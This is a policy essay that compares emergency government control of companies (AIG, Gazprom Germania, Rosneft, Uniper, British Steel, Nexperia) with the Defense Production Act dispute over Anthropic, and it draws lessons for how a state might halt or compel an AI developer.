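Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims in 2011, and almost 275,000 shareholders joined the case. Starr argued that if the government had authority to acquire the equity, it had carried out a taking and owed just compensation. If the government had no such authority, Starr argued, it had committed an illegal exaction, meaning that officials had unlawfully demanded money or property. In a 1960 case, for example, a shipping official had charged a company $20,000 for permission to sell two ships abroad. The official could have refused permission but had no power to charge for it, and the court ruled for the company.

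After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler decided in June 2015 that the AIG deal was an illegal exaction. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed emergency loans at interest, but the Act did not allow the central bank to take a borrower's shares or run its business. Putting the shares in a trust did not make the deal legal, because the New York Fed chose the trustees and the Treasury was the only beneficiary. The day after the deal, one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers had written that the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

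The government replied that AIG's board had agreed to the terms. Wheeler held that this was no defence, because a company cannot give officials a power that Congress has not given them. Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* calls the judgment the first decisive court rebuke of a government response to the financial crisis.

Yet Wheeler awarded the shareholders nothing. He measured their loss by asking what would have happened without the government:

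loss = value of the shares if the government had done nothing − value of the shares after the rescue

Wheeler found that without the loan, AIG would have filed for bankruptcy that week and its shares would have been worthless, so the shareholders had lost nothing. Starr wanted about $35.4 billion, based on a share price of $3.31 on 24 September, but the loan had raised that price. Wheeler cited the wartime tug case for the rule that the government need not pay for value it has created. Northern Rock's shareholders similarly could not claim the value of British state support.

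He also relied on the Omaha laundry rule that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the taker's gain. The rule had helped the laundry's owners, but it hurt AIG's shareholders because it let the government keep all of the roughly $22.7 billion it had made on its stake, by Wheeler's count.

Wheeler's comparison with doing nothing is open to question. Officials had testified that they could not let AIG fail, so doing nothing is an odd baseline. The unlawful part of the deal was the demand for equity, not the loan, so he could have asked what the shares would have been worth if the government had made the same loan for interest alone. But one of the government's experts argued that interest would not have covered the risk of lending to AIG, and the governors might not have approved a loan without the shares. Wheeler himself was uneasy about the result, and wrote that a government rescuing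 a company from bankruptcy could impose almost any terms without fear of paying damages.

### Whose claim it was

Both sides appealed, and the appeals court decided the case without ruling on either the equity or the damages. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost and Wallach, 2017), Chief Judge Sharon Prost, writing for the court, held that Starr lacked standing, the right to bring this claim, because the claim belonged to AIG.

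Prost reasoned that the government got its stake through new shares that AIG issued, not by taking existing shares from Starr or anyone else. The new shares reduced the value and voting power of every old share equally, so if AIG gave away too much for the loan, AIG was the injured party and any damages should go to it. Under the law of Delaware, where AIG was incorporated, shareholders can sometimes sue directly if a controlling shareholder makes the company issue shares on unfair terms. But Prost held that the government did not control AIG when the parties made the deal. It had enough bargaining power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but bargaining power alone does not give an outside lender the duties that someone already running the company owes shareholders.

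AIG itself could have sued, but its board declined, and the trial court had already dismissed the claims Starr brought on AIG's behalf. The government had sold its last AIG shares by the end of 2012, but the government's trustees had proposed candidates for AIG's board in 2009. The directors of a company that has been through such a takeover may therefore have little wish to challenge it. The SCOTUSblog page *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2018.

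The appeals court also set aside Wheeler's ruling on the illegal exaction, so the legality of the stake remains undecided. Judge Evan Wallach, who agreed with the result, thought section 13(3) did not prohibit the government from taking equity. Prost noted in a footnote that soon after the AIG deal, Congress passed a law requiring the Federal Reserve to report any potential equity it received for such loans. The law is some evidence that Congress did not consider the practice plainly illegal. In 2010 Congress restricted these loans to programmes open to many borrowers, so the Federal Reserve could not rescue a single company in this way today.

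### Two German companies under trusteeship

Germany's emergency began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Germany depended heavily on Russian gas and oil, and Russian state companies owned some of the German businesses that handled them.

The most urgent case was Gazprom Germania, a gas trading and storage group. In late March its Russian parent gave up its shares, which passed to a St Petersburg company whose real owner was unknown, according to Raue's *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?*. Because the buyer was from outside the European Union, it needed the German economics ministry's approval, which it did not have. The European Conservative reported in *German State Temporarily Takes Over Control of Gazprom Germania* that the companies behind the transfer had also ordered Gazprom Germania's liquidation.

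On 4 April the ministry appointed Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, as trustee and published the order the same day. The regulator took over all shareholders' voting rights, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Germany takes over control of German Gazprom subsidiary by using unprecedented measures* (2022). It could dismiss the managers but kept them. Four days later it announced an additional administrator with full power to act for the company (Bundesnetzagentur, 2022).

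A trustee does not own the company, so nobody had to agree on a price. In June the ministry put the trusteeship under the Energy Security Act, which Germany had amended in May to allow such orders. But the company needed money, and the state was reluctant to put billions into a business that still belonged to Gazprom or its successors. In November the state took full ownership and raised its loan to €13.8 billion, according to Global Trade Alert's *Germany*. It wrote the old shares down to zero and paid for new ones, so the former owner received no purchase price. The trusteeship ended on 15 December.

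Rosneft Deutschland, an oil company, held stakes in three refineries and had about 12 per cent of Germany's refining capacity. Its business partners were ending their dealings with it because of its Russian owner and the sanctions, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*. The ministry signed a trusteeship order on 14 September 2022, and the regulator took control two days later.

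Rosneft called this an expropriation and sued. In March 2023 the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig, as the court of first and last instance, upheld the order as suitable and necessary to protect energy supplies. Rosneft still owned its shares but had lost the right to manage the business. Each order lasted at most six months, and the ministry had extended the trusteeship six times by September 2025, according to OSW's *Germany* (2025).

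In February 2026 the ministry replaced these renewals with an order that has no fixed end date. According to Rosneft Deutschland (2026), the new trusteeship will end only when the companies no longer face a war-related ban on doing business. Rosneft sued again, and that case is on hold (*Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt*, 2026).

More than four years after the first order, Germany has neither bought the business nor paid Rosneft for it. Officials hesitated to nationalise it partly because they feared compensation claims, according to razomua.media. MOZ's *PCK in Schwedt* reported in November 2026 that the unresolved ownership was holding back investment around the Schwedt refinery. Michael Kellner, who was a junior economics minister in 2022, says in MOZ's *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt* that with hindsight Germany should have expropriated Rosneft at once.

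### Uniper, bought by agreement

Uniper was Germany's largest gas importer. Fortum, a power company majority-owned by the Finnish state, held about 78 per cent of it. Uniper had promised its customers gas at fixed prices. When Gazprom cut deliveries in June 2022, Uniper had to buy replacement gas for far more than it could charge and lost tens of millions of euros a day. It asked the German government for help on 8 July.

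Two weeks later the government, Fortum and Uniper agreed on a rescue in which Germany would take a 30 per cent stake. Then Gazprom cut deliveries again and Uniper's losses outgrew the package. On 21 September the three agreed that Germany would instead own almost the whole company. Germany would put €8 billion of capital into Uniper and pay Fortum about €500 million for its shares, at €1.70 each. Fortum had spent more than €6 billion on those shares, but it would also get back a €4 billion loan and be released from €4 billion in guarantees.

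Control passed three months later. Uniper's shareholders approved the deal on 19 December, the European Commission cleared the state aid the next day, and the sale closed on 21 December, 166 days after Uniper asked for help. Loans from the German state bank KfW kept the company trading in the meantime.

Fortum had accepted the price and made no claim against Germany for more. Uniper's major legal dispute was with Gazprom's export company over undelivered gas. In June 2024 arbitrators awarded Uniper more than €13 billion, although collecting it will be difficult. Fortum no longer had a stake in Uniper's claim.

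### What made the deals quick or slow

| Company | State's decision | Control passed | Price or compensation | Litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 16 September 2008 | 16–17 September 2008 | $500,000 and a loan of up to $85 billion, for 79.9 per cent | Shareholders won on legality but got no money, then lost on standing |
| Gazprom Germania | 4 April 2022 | Same day | No purchase price; old shares written down to zero in November | No leading judgment |
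| Rosneft Deutschland | 14 September 2022 | 16 September 2022 | None so far; Rosneft keeps title | Rosneft lost in March 2023; a second suit is on hold |
| Uniper | 21 September 2022, after a smaller deal on 22 July | 21 December 2022 | About €500 million to Fortum; €8 billion of new capital for Uniper | No claim by Fortum over the price |

What each owner could do without a deal explains most of the difference. AIG's directors had only hours before the company ran out of cash, and they believed an insurer could not survive bankruptcy. Uniper was also close to insolvency, but the state's loans postponed it and gave Fortum time to bargain over its loan and guarantees. Rosneft could keep its title and wait for the war to end. In 2024 it said it was willing to sell, but no sale followed. A profitable AI company with investors ready to support it would be in a position closer to Rosneft's than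 to AIG's.

Each additional party that must consent also adds time. The AIG deal needed approval only from the Federal Reserve's governors and AIG's board. Stock exchange rules normally required a shareholder vote before AIG could issue warrants on that scale, but its audit committee used an exception for cases where delay would endanger the company. The Uniper deal needed approval from Fortum, the German government, Uniper's shareholders and the European Commission. The Finnish government, as Fortum's majority owner, also had to be satisfied.

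Agreeing on value can take even longer. Nobody valued AIG's equity on 16 September, because the New York Fed asked for a percentage stake rather than offering a price. Accountants later valued the stake at $23 billion to $24.5 billion, far below the figure from Starr's expert, and the parties could hardly have settled that difference in one evening. In Uniper's case, the parties agreed on a value in July, but the next cut in gas deliveries made their agreement obsolete.

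A buyer needs the company's skilled staff mostly after the deal is signed. The New York Fed sent hundreds of officials and advisers into AIG, at AIG's expense, and still depended on the people who understood its contracts. In March 2009 AIG caused public outrage by paying about $165 million in retention bonuses to staff of the division that had nearly ruined it. Buying a company does not oblige its employees to stay. But after a buyout, managers have less reason to obstruct the new owner than the managers of the seized S. A. Woods shell factory had in 1942.

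In both agreed deals, the state supplied money long before it owned shares. A government in a hurry can therefore pay first and complete the purchase later, provided the owner gives up control in the meantime. AIG gave up control in this way, but Fortum did not.

### Is a deal made under threat just a seizure?

Jacob Frenkel, AIG's vice chairman, wrote on 22 September 2008 that the government "stole at gunpoint 80 percent of the company". The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group that supported Starr in the Supreme Court, called the deal a confiscation (WLF 2017). There is a lot of evidence for this view. AIG could not negotiate any of the main terms, and the government's lawyers designed the deal to avoid a shareholder vote. AIG also paid 12 per cent interest when Citigroup and Morgan Stanley were borrowing from the government at about 3.5 per cent, and no earlier borrower under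 section 13(3) had been made to give up equity.

But the government had not caused AIG's shortage of cash, whereas someone with a gun creates the danger that the victim pays to escape. If the board had refused, AIG would have been in the same position as before Geithner telephoned. A government lawyer told the trial court that if the Federal Reserve had wanted to harm AIG, "all it had to do was nothing". Truman's 1952 order, by contrast, applied to the steel companies whether they agreed or not. So a good way to tell a hard bargain from a seizure is to ask what the state will do to an owner who refuses.

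The answer is less clear when the state also controls the owner's alternatives. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary in 2008, called the Federal Reserve the "only fire station in town". When the only available rescuer demands most of a company in return for help, the owner's consent does not count for much, even if the rescuer did not cause the crisis. American courts disagree about whether the threat of bankruptcy leaves a company any real choice. In 1884 the Supreme Court found that a company had not acted voluntarily when its only alternative was to close its business. In 2012 a federal judge in New York, ruling in a related suit by Starr, wrote that a choice between a rock and a hard place was still a choice.

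When the state itself tells an owner to sell or face seizure, it matters whether the state could lawfully carry out the threat. A homeowner facing condemnation can refuse to sell and have a court set the price, so the city cannot offer much less than a court would award. If officials threaten something they have no power to do, the owner gets nothing of value for giving in, and the sale is much harder to distinguish from an unlawful seizure.

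A seller's consent does not give a government the legal authority to buy. Germany had amended its energy security law in July 2022 to allow rescues like Uniper's, so officials had a clear legal basis for buying the shares. AIG agreed to its rescue, but the Federal Reserve had no clear power to own an insurer, and the government spent more than six years in court as a result.

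## Emergency control without ownership: British Steel and Nexperia in 2025

A government that cannot wait to buy a company can take control of its decisions without taking its shares, as Germany did with its trusteeships. Britain and the Netherlands each did this in 2025 to a company with a Chinese owner. The British government took control of British Steel's steelworks to keep it running, which has cost more than £1 million a day. The Dutch government barred the chipmaker Nexperia from making major changes, and China responded by blocking exports of the company's chips.

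### Two years of talks, then twelve days

British Steel's steelworks in Scunthorpe, Lincolnshire, has the last two working blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. The Chinese group Jingye bought the company out of insolvency in March 2020, for £30 million in cash according to its accounts, and said it would invest £1.2 billion. From January 2023, Jingye and the Department for Business and Trade discussed replacing the furnaces with electric ones, which emit less carbon and need fewer workers.

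The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes those talks in *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). The government first offered £320 million, and in September 2023 British Steel asked for £744 million. On 24 March 2025 the government made a final offer of £500 million, which Jingye rejected the next day because it considered the sum too low and the conditions onerous. Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day and wanted to close the furnaces, perhaps as early as June.

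On 28 March officials told ministers that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and advised against intervening. The department had neither the budget nor the legal power to do so. Three days later it learned of cancelled orders and diverted cargoes of raw materials, which left the works only days from its minimum stocks. A blast furnace that cools too far is costly and difficult to restart, so Jingye could have closed the furnaces for good just by not buying ore. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but meetings on 9 and 10 April produced no agreement.

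On Saturday 12 April Parliament returned early from its Easter break and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* the same day. Jingye later complained, in a statement on the newswire AAP, that the Act had passed in just six hours. Officials and their advisers from the accountancy firm EY were at Scunthorpe that evening. The department's senior official had no time to assess whether the plan was feasible or good value, so the minister had to order the spending in writing. Officials had already considered emergency legislation in October 2024.

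### What the one-day Act allows

Under the Act, the Secretary of State can give notice to a steelmaker if its plant in England has stopped or might stop, and keeping it in use is in the public interest. The company and its directors must then obey the minister's directions, which can cover contracts, appointments, payments and whether the company may file for insolvency. If they disobey, or the minister sees a risk that they will, the minister may do anything the company could do, and the law treats those acts as the company's own. Officials may enter the site by force and require anyone there to help them.

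Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. Other companies in the same group also commit an offence if they deliberately hinder the steelmaker from obeying. That provision was useful against a parent company like Jingye, although a British court would struggle to jail a director who stayed in China.

The Act gives the owner little protection. The minister "may" pay compensation for losses and set up a scheme for doing so, but has no duty to do either. Nobody can sue a manager for following a direction. If the minister takes control of the plant, the state can reclaim its expenses as a debt from the steelmaker or from other companies in its group. An American court would probably treat this much control as a taking, as in *Pewee Coal*, which would entitle the owner to compensation.

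Directions may only serve the "continued and safe use" of the plant, so a minister could not use this Act to close it. Like the American wartime statutes, it is meant to keep production going. But the same design could work for halting an AI system if a legislature reversed the purpose. Without a valuation or a sale, a minister with all of an AI developer's powers could cancel its rented computing power, revoke its customers' access and order its engineers to hand over passwords.

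### The cost of keeping the furnaces running

The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. According to Wikipedia's *British Steel (2016–present)*, workers also kept Jingye executives out of parts of the plant. British Steel announced an interim chief executive on 14 April and said on 22 April that both furnaces were secure. On 25 April the works was only one day from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. A shipment arrived on 30 April.

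By the end of January 2026 the department had issued 17 instructions. It had to order British Steel to accept public money. The Treasury approved each payment, the department instructed the company to take it, and officials then notified Jingye in writing. The payments count as loans, but they have no interest rate or repayment schedule, and the National Audit Office saw no sign that British Steel could repay them.

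The intervention had cost £377 million by then, including £15 million for advisers. Most of the money went on raw materials, wages and energy. Steel production was below target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old and Jingye had spent too little on maintenance. The Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) put the funding at £555 million by 18 June 2026, rising by £1.3 million a day. In 14 months the state had spent more than the £500 million it had offered Jingye, and it still had no new furnaces.

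Whether this was worth it depends on how much a country needs to make its own steel from ore. Officials had estimated that closure could cost the local economy up to £802 million over five years in a reasonable worst case, but that £253 million of public help could reduce the loss to about £300 million. That help and the remaining loss total about £550 million, roughly what the state had already spent by June 2026. These figures leave out national security and some £300 million in extra costs for Network Rail, which runs the tracks and buys most of its rail from Scunthorpe. In October 2023, however, officials had advised that the security arguments for keeping the furnaces were "not substantiated".

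### From control to ownership

Because Jingye kept its shares, nobody had to agree on a price in April 2025. But this also left the government paying for a business it could not freely sell or reorganise, according to SteelOrbis' *UK plans full nationalization of British Steel amid mounting losses*. Jingye had reportedly refused £100 million for the company and earlier sought more than £1 billion. The National Audit Office concluded that the department had intervened without a clear exit strategy.

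The government introduced a nationalisation bill on 14 May 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July, and the state took ownership the next day, 15 months after it had taken control. A minister told Parliament that the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn and that the compensation "could be nil", according to Westminster Brief's *British Steel*. Westminster Brief also reports that Lords amendments ensured the valuer would consider environmental and safety liabilities.

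Whether the valuer counts the state's own loans could decide the result. British Steel expected its debts to exceed its assets by £866 million in June 2026, a figure that presumably includes those loans. If the valuer counts them, the company will be worth less partly because the state kept it running at a loss after Jingye had decided to close the furnaces. Jingye could fairly object, but the government could answer that a steel company with heavy losses and cold furnaces would not have been worth much either.

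Jingye may be able to seek compensation under the investment treaty between Britain and China, without relying on British law. In June 2026 it opened formal consultations under the treaty and said its £1.2 billion investment was gone, according to Caixin's *Chinese Owner of British Steel Seeks Compensation From U.K. After State Takeover* (2026). Parliament ended Burmah Oil's claim in 1965 by changing the law, but it cannot rewrite a treaty on its own. In late August Jingye was still demanding payment for all its losses, according to *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026).

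### The Dutch order

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that control parts of a car such as the headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech owns it, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. The law dates from 1952, and no minister had invoked it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

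For one year, the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs issued order against Nexperia over governance concerns* describes the order as a power to block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's hold on critical technology. Ordinary production could continue, and because the minister did not take over running the company, the state had no wages or suppliers to pay.

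The Dutch government acted on signs that Zhang was moving assets and intellectual property to a foreign entity. Nexperia's chips were not in short supply at the time. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) explains that the order was meant to stop the chips from becoming unavailable in a future emergency. This broad reading of an emergency law would be useful to a government worried about AI, since officials would want to act before a dangerous model had done any harm.

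Alongside the minister's order, Nexperia itself went to court in October. It asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies, to stop what Nexperia (2026) calls "severe mismanagement". The allegations came from senior European executives at the company, according to China Daily. The court went further than the minister had. It suspended Zhang, arranged for a temporary director and put the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent administration. Wingtech kept its financial interest but could no longer choose who ran the business.

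### China's response

China's commerce ministry banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October, eight days before the Dutch government announced its order. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but packages most of the finished chips in China, so the ban also blocked chips made from European wafers. The chips are cheap, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them. AP reported that the dispute sent "shock waves" through the world's car industry. Honda halted a plant in Mexico in late October.

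The company also began to split. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff that they could refuse instructions from the Dutch head office, and the head office stopped sending it wafers. Within weeks, the order had led to a shortage of the chips it was meant to keep available. The court suspended Zhang at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the Chinese reaction the order alone provoked.

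A trade deal between China and the United States largely provided the way out. According to IO+, a Dutch technology news site, the deal allowed Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume exports. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension "a constructive step" and described China's measures to restore supply as a show of goodwill.

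### Rulings in Amsterdam and claims in China

Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia when the order was suspended, because the court's measures stayed in force. In January 2026, Wingtech and Zhang asked the court not to order an investigation. DLN News (2026) reports that their lawyers presented Zhang as a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through difficult geopolitics. On 11 February the court ordered the investigation, finding valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, including in its handling of a conflict of interest. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, Zhang remained suspended and Wingtech did not recover its voting rights.

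Wingtech and Nexperia are now seeking damages from each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan, more than $1 billion, from Nexperia and other defendants, accusing them of carrying out or helping to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch side (Zhang Jie, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two Chinese Nexperia companies, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*), which Wingtech denies.

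In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and related parties to withdraw some of their claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if they refused. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The penalties may still worry its investors. Wingtech's shares fell 8.6 per cent on 16 November and had lost more than 70 per cent of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

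Wingtech's suit shows that obeying an emergency order can carry legal risk. The British Act protects managers who follow a minister's directions, but a Chinese court does not have to respect that protection. Managers with assets or colleagues in the owner's country might hesitate to obey unless the government giving the order promises to cover foreign judgments against them.

### Why the two cases went differently

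| | British Steel | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Control 12 days after officials learned that supplies were running out | Order in force on the day the minister issued it |
| Legislation | A new Act, passed in one day | An unused Act from 1952 |
| State's control | Power to direct the company or act in its place | Veto over major changes; a court separately suspended the chief executive |
| Local managers | Interim managers and workers cooperated | European executives sought help from the court; the Chinese unit resisted |
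| Foreign response | Protests and a treaty claim | An export ban within days |
| Main cost | £555 million of public funding by 18 June 2026 | Lost output for Nexperia and carmakers |
| Position in late 2026 | State-owned, with compensation unsettled | Order suspended, court measures still in force |

The Dutch minister acted faster because a law was already available. But Parliament passed its new law in a single day, which shows that legislation can be quick when ministers have studied the options and most politicians agree. The British government's real constraint was the stock of ore, which gave it nearly two weeks to act.

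Both governments depended on insiders who wanted them to succeed. Steelworkers wanted the furnaces to stay open, and Nexperia's European executives wanted Zhang removed. A government that switches off an AI company's main product should expect less help, since employees could lose their jobs and the value of their shares. It might still get help from staff who had already warned that the model was dangerous.

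The difference in China's retaliation probably has more to do with leverage than with anger. China's government also objected strongly when Britain nationalised British Steel, according to China Daily's *Jingye eyes 'legal remedies' as UK nationalizes steel* (2026). But while China could stop most of Nexperia's chips at its own border, it had little to withhold from the Scunthorpe steelworks, which could buy ore from other countries and whose most important customer was the British railway network.

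### When the owner, the parts or the customers are abroad

A government can take control of a facility on its own territory even if the owner is foreign, as Britain did in an evening with Jingye's steelworks at Scunthorpe. The owner's nationality matters afterwards, because a foreign company can bring a treaty claim, sue in its home country's courts and ask its government for help. A country that took over an American company's data centre could expect all three.

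Foreign parts of a business are a more serious obstacle. The Dutch order and the Amsterdam rulings bound Nexperia's head office, but the plants in China could keep operating without the head office. An AI developer's foreign subsidiary could do the same if it held a copy of the model weights, and unlike those plants, it would not need a regular supply of wafers. To halt the system, the government would have to act before the copy left the country or get help from the other country's government.

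Retaliation against a halt would also work differently. China's export ban was effective because the Dutch wanted chips. If a government wants a model switched off, a foreign state that withheld parts of the model would only help the shutdown. The foreign state would have to withhold something else, such as AI chips, cloud services or software updates for unrelated businesses. Small countries that import nearly all of these would be badly exposed, even if the model they had stopped was plainly dangerous.

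An emergency order can harm foreign customers who had no say in it. Honda had no part in the quarrel over Nexperia's management, and a hospital abroad might lose an AI service overnight because of an order it had never heard of. The hospital's government would then have good reason to press for a quick restart. The Dutch government consulted closely with its European and international partners before it suspended its order. A government planning to halt an AI system would do better to consult the most affected countries before it acts, although each country it tells increases the risk that the owner learns of the plan and moves the system's weights.

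## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's 2026 threat to Anthropic

The Dutch minister could act against Nexperia quickly because a supply law from 1952 was already in force. The closest American equivalent is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude, nearly the opposite of halting it, but the dispute raised the question of how much the Act lets officials demand from an AI company.

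### What remains of the 1950 Act

The original Act had seven titles, and Title II let the president requisition property. In 1953 Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The requisition power lapsed, along with powers over wages and prices, labour disputes and credit, leaving mainly a power to make companies supply things. Title II would have been an awkward basis for halting an AI system anyway, because the president had to find that national defence urgently needed the use of the property, that no other source would do, and that attempts to get it on fair terms had failed.

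Title I contains the compulsory powers. Under a priority order, a firm must accept a government contract and fill it ahead of its other work. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that priority orders are routine in defence purchasing, while allocation is largely untested. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

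Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. If a firm delays a civilian customer to fill a priority order, the customer cannot recover damages for the delay, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But the government does not promise to cover the firm's losses if someone sues anyway. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make it reimburse two companies that had produced the herbicide Agent Orange under such orders and then settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. A foreign court might also give little weight to the firm's protection from damages.

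Under Title III, the government can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to firms that expand production, but no firm has to accept them. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration announced up to $150 million for American refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

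Title VII lets officials demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights, but President Trump later revoked the order. Title VII also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate for national defence and gain a defence against antitrust claims. The president must first find a possible direct threat to the national defence. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that Trump made a finding in those words on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about munitions and supply chains.

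### General Motors and the ventilators

A priority order works best on a company that is able and fairly willing to do the job. On 27 March 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators, Trump told the health secretary to use Title I on General Motors. GM was already preparing a factory in Kokomo, Indiana, with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker. But GM had been negotiating with the government over quantity and price, and Trump accused it of wasting time.

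On 8 April the health department announced a priority-rated contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. General Motors completed the contract around the end of August. It kept control of its factory and workers throughout, and the government paid the contract price, so no court had to determine compensation. The order probably ended the negotiations sooner, but its overall effect is hard to judge because the project had begun without it.

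### An Act that keeps nearly expiring

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived them, and in December 2025 it extended them to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to the text in the Congressional Record for 1 September. The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of 5 December, the compulsory powers had six days left unless Congress extended them again.

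The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the few provisions that never expire, including the protection for firms that comply and the section on voluntary agreements. But if the rest lapsed, a president who then issued a new priority order would have no statute authorizing it and would be in much the same position as Truman in 1952.

H.R. 7688 would give the Act a longer renewal, until September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also narrow Title I. The president can now use it whenever national defence seems to require it, but under the bill its use would have to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public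 health emergency. That would make the Act harder to use in an ordinary contract dispute but would be a small obstacle in an AI emergency, since a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation.

### Two refusals and a Friday deadline

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon agreed to a contract with Anthropic that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. But in January 2026, Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

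On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to agree to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if it refused, the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon's main argument was that the law and the government, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but did not want to ask a company's permission during an operation. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that AI could combine scattered data about people into detailed profiles on a scale the law had not anticipated. He also pointed out that the two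 threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

Some of the criticism came from the Act's supporters in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that lawmakers had not passed the Act to provide "tools to extort American companies", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Warren and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the Act in this way would destroy the bipartisan agreement that had kept it in force.

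### New terms or a new model

Whether the threat was lawful depended on what the Pentagon would order. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes two possible demands. The government might demand the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model.

The first demand is a close legal question. The government could argue that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. The allocation power seems to help it, because the president may set "conditions". Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Commerce Department's regulations give the company some support, because a firm may normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who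 will not meet its regular terms. But the department can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act and AI, thought neither side was certain to win, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

The second demand would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The Act does not clearly let officials make a company create something it does not ordinarily sell, and the Supreme Court had just rejected Trump's broad reading of an emergency law in the tariff case. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Anthropic could also claim that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech, though courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

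Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI was relying on a more general law than the Defense Production Act, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position.

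The same distinction would matter to a government that wanted a safer model. Officials might prefer to order a developer to train a dangerous skill out of its model rather than close the whole service, but that order would also demand a new product. The order would at least serve a defence purpose if the skill were the ability to attack power stations.

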